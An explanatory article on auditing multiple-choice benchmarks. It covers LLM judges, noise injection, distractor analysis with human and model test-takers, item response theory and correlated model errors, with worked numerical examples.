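The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with thousands of human labels. On benchmark items, the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.53. On student exams, its kappa was only 0.33, and it matched the labels 86% of the time. A program that never flagged anything would have matched them 93% of the time, because exam writers seldom broke the rules. These figures are averages over all 19 rules, some of which are very easy to check, such as whether an option reads "none of the above". Recognizing a second correct answer takes knowledge of the subject and is probably harder.

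Moderate agreement is a particular problem when faults are rare. Suppose 5% of items are ambiguous, and a judge flags 70% of these but also 10% of the sound ones. It will flag 13% of all items, and nearly three quarters of those flags will be wrong. Something like this may have happened with MMLU, where *BenchMarker* flags 10% of items for having more than one correct answer, while the human experts estimated that only 6.49% have any fault. The two reviews used different samples and definitions, but the gap is a good reason to treat the judges' flags as a list for people to review.

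#### Repeating the observation

For some items, a program can check the key by collecting new evidence. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior, including multiple-choice questions about how it will respond to a prompt. The key describes one of its responses, and each distractor describes how a different model responded to the same prompt. For example, a question might ask how the response to "Tell me a dad joke" begins, with options such as going straight into the joke or greeting the user first.

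Every option describes something a model did, so the distractors are plausible. But a distractor such as greeting the user could also be correct if Qwen does that next time. The researchers drew four new responses from Qwen and showed them to another model, Claude Haiku, along with the question and options. Haiku had to choose the one option that described at least three of the four responses, or answer "none". This check is *blind*, meaning that the checker has to find the right option without relying on the stored key.

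Checking four responses removes many unstable keys, but not all. If Qwen goes straight into the joke 90% of the time, at least three of the four responses will do so, and the key will pass, in 95% of checks. If it does so only half the time, the key will still pass in 31% of checks.

Haiku also could not report that two options fit equally well, because it could choose only one option or "none". An earlier step dropped items when two of the original responses were indistinguishable on the point in question, but Haiku carried out that step and wrote the options too. A different checker that could select several options would be better at finding ambiguity.

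This method doesn't work unchanged for most benchmarks, because repeatedly asking a model which of several animals is a mammal only shows the answer the model tends to give, which may be wrong.

#### Replacing the distractors with cities

Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, tried a method called *noise injection*. They replaced every distractor with a city name, such as Paris, Seoul or Tokyo, and had three small models answer again. The answer marked correct should now be obvious, so if models still miss it, the item may be flawed.

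The method raised models' average accuracy from 60.2% to 98.6% on 1,000 MMLU items, and to between 98.5% and 99.7% on samples of the same size from three other benchmarks. The researchers then reviewed 30 items that models still missed.

Of these, 21 were false alarms that the cities had caused. Fifteen had negative stems, such as "Which of these is not part of an atom?" The key is "isotope", but "Paris" is also a correct answer. In the other six, a city happened to be a reasonable answer. For example, one question asked where some people went to try blowfish, and one of the options was now Tokyo.

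The remaining nine had possible faults, including three wrong keys. One of these keys is the destruction of the ozone layer, for a question about which *biotic* factor (one involving living things) could affect a population's growth. The correct answer is a distractor about a sudden loss of animals used as food. In another item, a spreadsheet program had apparently turned the fractions into dates, so the probability of rolling a three with one die appeared as "6-Jan".

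Noise injection can expose a wrong or unreadable key, because a model may prefer an unrelated option, such as a city. This check isn't reliable, since a model may also pick a wrong key just because it is on the right topic.

The method is much worse at finding a second correct answer, because it removes the distractor that is also correct. In the ambiguous mammal item, for example, noise injection might replace the seal and the other distractors with Paris, Seoul and Tokyo. A model would then choose the dolphin, and the item would pass.

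The comparison with human experts also shows that noise injection misses most faults. Song and Park found 373 of their items in MMLU-Redux, and the experts had marked nine of these as faulty. Noise injection flagged only two items, both among the nine. Flagged items are therefore worth checking, but the absence of a flag is little evidence that an item is sound.

A better way to find a second correct answer is to remove the key and keep the distractors. If a competent person still finds a good answer, the item is ambiguous. Song and Park ran a version of this test for another purpose, replacing the key with "No Answer". The small models they tested chose "No Answer" in only 17% of MMLU items and 41% of items from the science benchmark ARC. Models that pick distractors this often can't show which ones are defensible, so this check needs experts or much more capable models.

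### What happens after a repair

Fixing one fault can leave a benchmark with more of another. In the *BenchMarker* audit, GoldenSwag had far fewer items with several correct answers than HellaSwag did, but more items whose options didn't match the stem grammatically.

| Fault that the judges flagged | HellaSwag | GoldenSwag |
|---|---|---|
| More than one correct answer | 18% | 4% |
| Options of unequal length | 52% | 43% |
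| Inconsistent grammar | 68% | 79% |

The ten models' average accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, as one would expect after removing ambiguous items. The share of items with grammar faults also rose, probably because GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag and its filters removed a larger share of the grammatical items than of the others.

Rewriting items can also introduce errors. When models rewrote TruthfulQA items for Balepur and colleagues, the judges found new errors in 56% to 68% of the rewritten items, depending on the model, and only 26% to 32% had no errors.

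Some of the new errors may be false alarms, because 19 judges have many chances to make a mistake. For example, if an item initially passes 15 rules and each judge has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging the new version, 54% of the rewritten items will appear to have at least one new error. Even so, a repaired item needs the same checks as a new one.

### How much do writing flaws change the scores?

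Models scored eight points lower on items that broke two or more rules. Some benchmarks are both harder and worse written than others, but this doesn't fully explain the gap, which also appears within individual benchmarks. Balepur and colleagues could make the comparison within 11 of the 12 benchmarks, and accuracy was lower on the flawed items in all 11. The gap ranged from 3 points on ARC and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, to 18 points on Social IQa.

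Removing the flawed items also changed the order of the leading models:

| Model | All items | Without flawed items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1st) | 95.8% (2nd) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.4% (2nd) | 93.7% (4th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3rd) | 96.1% (1st) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4th) | 95.3% (3rd) |

Across all ten models, the correlation between the rankings before and after the items were removed was 0.927. Removing the same number of items at random gave an average correlation of 0.986, so the rankings changed more than chance would explain.

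That doesn't prove that bad writing had distorted the original ranking. Seven of the 12 benchmarks appear to have flaws in more than 90% of their items, so removing the flawed items nearly eliminates whole benchmarks, especially those about common sense. The remaining items come mostly from student exams. The models may have changed rank because some are better at science and mathematics, and removing items at random doesn't control for this. Gemini models also judged 12 of the 19 rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself judged seven of these, and it may do especially well on items that it judges to be clear. A fairer test would repair the flawed items, have people confirm the repairs, and compare the models on both versions.

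### One item from start to finish

Consider an invented item for a biology benchmark. The stem is "Which gas do plants take in from the air?", the key is carbon dioxide, and the distractors are oxygen, nitrogen and helium. A complete check might go like this:

1. The writer notes what the item tests and why each distractor is wrong. The item is meant to test photosynthesis, and the note for oxygen reads "plants give this off". That is true, but it doesn't show that plants never take oxygen in.
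2. Three biologists answer the stem without seeing the options. Two write "carbon dioxide", and one writes "carbon dioxide, and oxygen for respiration".
3. Other biologists each judge a single option. Most of those who see "oxygen" call it correct, because plants need oxygen to release energy from sugar.
4. A new group answers the whole item without knowing the key. Everyone chooses carbon dioxide, the most familiar answer. A check that relied on votes would have stopped here and accepted the item with perfect agreement.
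5. The same group sees the item again with "none of these" in place of carbon dioxide. Most of them now choose oxygen. Noise injection would have missed this, because carbon dioxide is easy to pick out from three cities.
6. An adjudicator reads the reasons and decides that oxygen is defensible, since the stem doesn't mention photosynthesis.
7. The writer changes the stem to "Which gas do plants use as a raw material for making sugar?" Oxygen is now wrong but still tempting, because it is a product of the same process. The writer also replaces helium, which nobody chose, with sulfur dioxide, so that carbon dioxide is no longer the only compound among the options.
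8. New reviewers repeat the checks on the revised item. Sulfur dioxide would have been defensible under the old stem, because leaves absorb some of it from polluted air, but plants don't make sugar from it. The options have changed, so the item also needs another options-only test. If a reviewer can still make a sound case for a distractor, the writer has to revise the item again or drop it.

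## What do test-takers' choices show about each distractor?

Reviewers can judge whether a distractor is defensible, but finding out how many people it fools requires giving the test. *Distractor analysis* counts how many test-takers chose each option and compares the choices of those who did well on the rest of the test with the choices of those who did badly.

Suppose 300 people answer the question "Which planet is closest to Earth?", and the key is Venus. The table divides them into three groups of 100 by their scores on the other items.

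| Option | Strong | Middling | Weak | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus (key) | 62 | 58 | 36 | 156 |
| Mars | 10 | 30 | 56 | 96 |
| Mercury | 28 | 12 | 8 | 48 |
| Neptune | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mars is a good distractor because many weak test-takers choose it and few strong ones do. Nobody chooses Neptune, so the item effectively has only three options.

Mercury is the worrying distractor because strong test-takers chose it more than three times as often as weak ones. Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet, but Mercury is closer on average because Venus spends much of its time on the far side of the Sun. The item is ambiguous, and adding "at its closest approach" to the stem would fix it. If the strong group had chosen Mercury more often than Venus, the first thing to suspect would be a wrong answer key.

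Counts of test-takers' choices only show which items someone should reread. In the TOEFL trial by Susanti and colleagues, stronger students also favored some distractors that were tempting but wrong.

### Difficulty, discrimination and the 5% rule

*Item difficulty* is the share of test-takers who choose the key, here 156 out of 300, or 52%. Despite the name, a higher figure means an easier item.

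*Discrimination* is the share of strong test-takers who choose an option minus the share of weak ones who do. It should be positive for the key and negative for every distractor. Here it is +0.26 for Venus, −0.46 for Mars and +0.20 for Mercury.

Many researchers instead use the correlation between choosing an option and the total score. Testa, Toscano and Rosato (2018) explain how this can mislead in *Distractor Efficiency in an Item Pool for a Statistics Classroom Exam*. The usual correlation compares the people who chose a distractor with everyone else, including those who chose worse distractors. On a hard item, people who choose a subtle distractor may score above the class average but below those who chose the key. In one of their examples, a distractor has a correlation of +0.05 by the usual method and −0.15 when the people who chose it are compared only with those who chose the key.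 On their statistics exam, the narrower comparison raised the share of distractors with negative discrimination from 88% to 95%.

Mercury fails both comparisons. If the three groups average 80, 60 and 40 points on the rest of the test, the people who chose Mercury average 68, which is higher than the 63 for those who chose Venus and the 60 for all test-takers.

Under the 5% rule, a distractor is *functioning* if at least 5% of test-takers choose it and it attracts more weak test-takers than strong ones. Mars meets both conditions. Neptune fails because fewer than 5% choose it. Enough test-takers choose Mercury, but it fails because it attracts more strong ones than weak ones.

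#### Why 5% is too strict for easy items

If 95% of test-takers answer an item correctly, only 5% choose a distractor. At most one distractor can then reach the 5% threshold, and only if everyone who answers incorrectly chooses it. The others would fail the rule even if no one could have made them more tempting.

Pan and Jiang (2022), in *Examining distractor qualities of pediatrics subject tests from a national assessment*, tried a threshold that falls as items get easier:

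threshold = 0.1 × (1 − share correct)

| Share correct | Average share for each of four distractors | Sliding threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 5% | 2% |
| 95% | 1.25% | 0.5% |

They applied both thresholds to 19 five-option items that 44,332 Chinese medical students had answered. On the four easiest items, the fixed rule flagged 11 of the 16 distractors and the sliding rule flagged six. Across all 19 items, the fixed rule flagged 32 of the 76 distractors and the sliding rule flagged 25. The sliding rule is stricter than the fixed one when fewer than half the students are right, so it flagged some distractors on hard items that the fixed rule did not.

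When everyone answers an item correctly, no threshold can separate its good distractors from its bad ones. The sliding threshold drops to zero and flags nothing, even though the item may be easy because its distractors are implausible.

### How many distractors work?

*An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009) analyzes 514 four-option items that nursing teachers in Hong Kong wrote for their own exams. *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* (Rogausch, Hofer and Krebs, 2010) analyzes 737 five-option items from the Swiss federal medical exams, which over 600 candidates took each year.

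| Functioning distractors | Nursing items (three distractors) | Medical items (four distractors) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3% | 26.2% |
| One | 34.8% | 36.8% |
| Two | 39.1% | 24.0% |
| Three | 13.8% | 10.2% |
| Four | – | 2.8% |

The nursing items averaged 1.54 functioning distractors and the medical items 1.27, even though each medical item had one more distractor and its distractors only had to be chosen by at least 5% of candidates to count as functioning. In the medical exams, 68.3% of distractors did not meet that threshold.

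That figure makes the Swiss writers look worse than they were. In the 2005 exams, candidates got about 78% of the items right, which left 22% of the answers for four distractors, an average of 5.5% each. Unless the wrong answers were spread almost evenly, some distractors had to fall below 5%. The nursing students got about 66% right, which left an average of about 11% for each of three distractors.

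Rogausch and colleagues argue for a threshold of 1% in exams like theirs. Usually no more than 5% of candidates fail, so a distractor that attracts 2% may be attracting the candidates the exam is meant to fail. The data give this some support, since people who chose distractors below the 5% threshold typically scored 6.5 points below the median candidate, compared with 2.3 points for people who chose more popular distractors. With a threshold of 1%, only 31.5% of distractors fall short, and 30.3% of items have four that meet it.

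The nursing results have a different weakness, which is their small samples. Six of the seven exams had only 73 to 75 students, so a distractor passed 5% if four students chose it, and the strong and weak groups had about 20 students each. According to the published counts, 196 of the 1,542 distractors reached 5% but were chosen by strong students at least as often as by weak ones. Some of these may be second correct answers, but with groups this small, others are probably due to chance.

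#### What another option adds

Removing the least popular distractors has little effect on test results. Tarrant and colleagues simulated this by dropping one option from most items and randomly reassigning the students who had chosen it to the remaining options. Average scores rose by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Average reliability, a 0-to-1 measure of how consistently a test ranks people, fell from 0.76 to 0.75.

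Removing two of the four distractors from the Swiss questions had a larger effect, and its size depended on what the candidates who had chosen them would have done instead. For internal medicine, reliability fell from 0.74 to 0.71 if those candidates guessed again, and to 0.62 if they all switched to the correct answer.

Writers can spot useless distractors before an exam only some of the time. Rogausch and colleagues asked 37 experienced clinicians to mark the least plausible options. On items with one or two distractors that under 1% of candidates had chosen, a clinician's first pick was one of those distractors in 52% of cases, compared with between 25% and 50% for picking at random.

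These results support Haladyna's advice to write three options, at least for classroom exams. Tarrant and colleagues sensibly add that items need not all have the same number of options, and that a writer with three good distractors should keep all three.

Test-takers' choices also give reason to doubt that expanding a benchmark from four options to ten will make correct answers much harder to guess. Exam writers average one or two functioning distractors per item, and a ten-option item needs nine. Language models may find more good distractors than busy teachers do, but having ten options doesn't show that an item has nine good distractors.

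### One model's probabilities

Benchmark designers rarely have hundreds of human test-takers. COLUMBUS had five, so one stray choice would give a distractor a 20% selection rate. A cheap substitute is to measure the probability one model assigns to each option.

Song and Park, who also devised the noise injection test, measure this with *normalized residual entropy*. It shows how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options it did not choose:

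H = −Σ *qᵢ* log₂ *qᵢ* / log₂(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of options, and *qᵢ* is option *i*'s share of the probability left after the model's choice. Suppose a model gives 0.80 to the option it chooses and 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02 to the others. Dividing these three by their total of 0.20 gives shares of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Their entropy is 1.05, and dividing that by log₂ 3, or 1.58, gives 0.67. The result would be 1 if the three options were equally likely and 0 if one had all the remaining probability.

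A high value doesn't necessarily mean that the distractors are good. The formula uses only the options' shares of the remaining probability, so probabilities of 0.0015, 0.0003 and 0.0002 also give 0.67, even though the model assigns 99.8% to its choice. Three equally absurd distractors would score 1, the maximum. When the model chooses a distractor, the remaining options include the key, so the value no longer describes only distractors.

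Song and Park found that the items with high values differ from model to model. Among three small models, the average rank correlation between two models' values for the same items (where 0 means no relationship) ranged from 0.03 on MMLU to 0.18 on CommonsenseQA. With three larger models added, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.09 across the four benchmarks.

One model's residual entropy therefore can't be used to decide which items need better distractors, because using another model would identify different items. Song and Park use it only to describe whole benchmarks. Models could still be useful as test-takers, since the options that many models choose may be more informative than the small probabilities that one model assigns to the remaining options.

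### Many models as test-takers

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analyzed the responses of 189 models to 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. They started from the *nominal response model*, a formula from 1972 for the chance that a test-taker of ability θ (theta) chooses option *k*:

P(*k*) = exp(*aₖ*θ + *cₖ*) / Σ exp(*aⱼ*θ + *cⱼ*)

The sum runs over all the options. *c* measures an option's general appeal, and *a* measures how that appeal changes with ability. The table gives an invented example in which the key has *a* = 1.5 and *c* = 0, a subtle distractor has *a* = 0 and *c* = 0.4, and a crude distractor has *a* = −1.5 and *c* = −0.4.

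| Ability | Key | Subtle distractor | Crude distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (weak) | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 0 (average) | 32% | 47% | 21% |
| 2 (strong) | 93% | 7% | 0% |

A test-taker who chooses a subtle distractor is probably more able than one who chooses a crude distractor, but ordinary scoring gives both zero. In one real science item, the correct answer is "the Sun" and the subtle distractor is "Saturn".

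Fei and colleagues extended the formula to allow for habits such as preferring a particular letter. They found that knowing which wrong option a model chose roughly doubled, on average, the information an item gives about ability. Rankings based only on wrong answers correlated at 0.94 with those based on all the information.

The gain matters most for short tests, because right-or-wrong scoring over the whole collection already reached 0.98. The models ranged from tiny 2019 models to large 2026 ones, and all of them answered without reasoning first. A distractor that separates two very weak models adds to the average but doesn't help compare the best ones.

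Newer benchmarks tended to have more distractors that were the most likely choice at some level of ability, and many averaged more than one such distractor per item. This requirement is stricter than attracting 5% of test-takers, so the figure can't be compared directly with the exam results. It suggests that some recent distractors attract models well.

#### A hundred models are not a hundred people

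Models tend to make the same mistakes. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found that every pair chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more in their errors. Two models from different companies, with no known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In a legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed an item chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average.

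This makes percentages from a group of models less reliable than they look. If any two models' choices have a correlation of *r*, then *n* models estimate a distractor's popularity about as precisely as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 models are equivalent to about nine independent ones. A distractor may reach 5% because five versions of the same model chose it.

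In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for items on which success had little or no relation to success on other items. They gave the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks to human reviewers. In the best case, 84% of the items had a real fault. Some of the faults were in the grading program, which marked "$7.00" wrong because the reference answer was "7". They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations for this kind of analysis.

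Shared errors can also reveal a faulty question. Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option that was marked wrong. In six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a test. For each item, they fitted one curve that assumes the strongest models will choose the keyed answer and another that assumes they won't. If the second curve fits the answers of their 114 models better, the key is suspect. Strong language models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key, but a mistake shared by the strong models taking the test and those judging the items could count as a correctly detected wrong key. Items with no single best answer mostly ranked lower, so the method is better at finding wrong keys than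 ambiguous items.

### Do models and students fall for the same distractors?

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models with students on 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students. For the larger models, the correlation between a distractor's popularity with students and the probability a model assigned to it ranged from 0.28 to 0.37.

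When a model chose a wrong answer, it picked the distractor that students chose most often between 49% and 59% of the time. Choosing evenly among three distractors would give 33%. Human errors therefore predict model errors better than chance, but a teacher who used one of these models to find the most tempting distractor would often get the wrong one. The match was weaker, at 39% to 44%, when the models rated each option's text separately instead of choosing a letter.

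The larger models' errors resembled students' errors slightly more closely, but there were far fewer of them. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, missed 1,781 questions, while a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family missed 435. These models are now old, and current ones would probably miss even fewer. Having fewer mistakes to study makes it harder to use models to test distractors for students, so Liu and colleagues suggest using small models, whose errors are more numerous and almost as similar to those of students.

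### What changes as models improve

A distractor can stop working when test-takers get stronger, even if its wording stays the same. In the table with the subtle and crude distractors, the crude one attracts 90% of weak test-takers and almost no strong ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes the same point with real data. Its 2026 analysis of 1,000 MMLU-Pro items found that many were already very easy for 72 models released after June 2024. The distractors in those items may still work well for students or weaker models.

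As models improve, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of their errors. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have a wrong key. A model that knows the right answers to those items will be marked wrong on all 20, and for simplicity, assume every other model is too. A model that fails 30% of the other 980 items will miss 314 in all, and only 6% of its misses will come from wrong keys. If a model fails just 1% of the 980, it will miss about 30 in all, two thirds of them because of wrong keys.

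A distractor that weak models choose is probably tempting, but if the strongest models choose it, someone should check whether it is correct. Truong and colleagues recommend adding new models to the analysis every quarter. This would also show which distractors models no longer choose.
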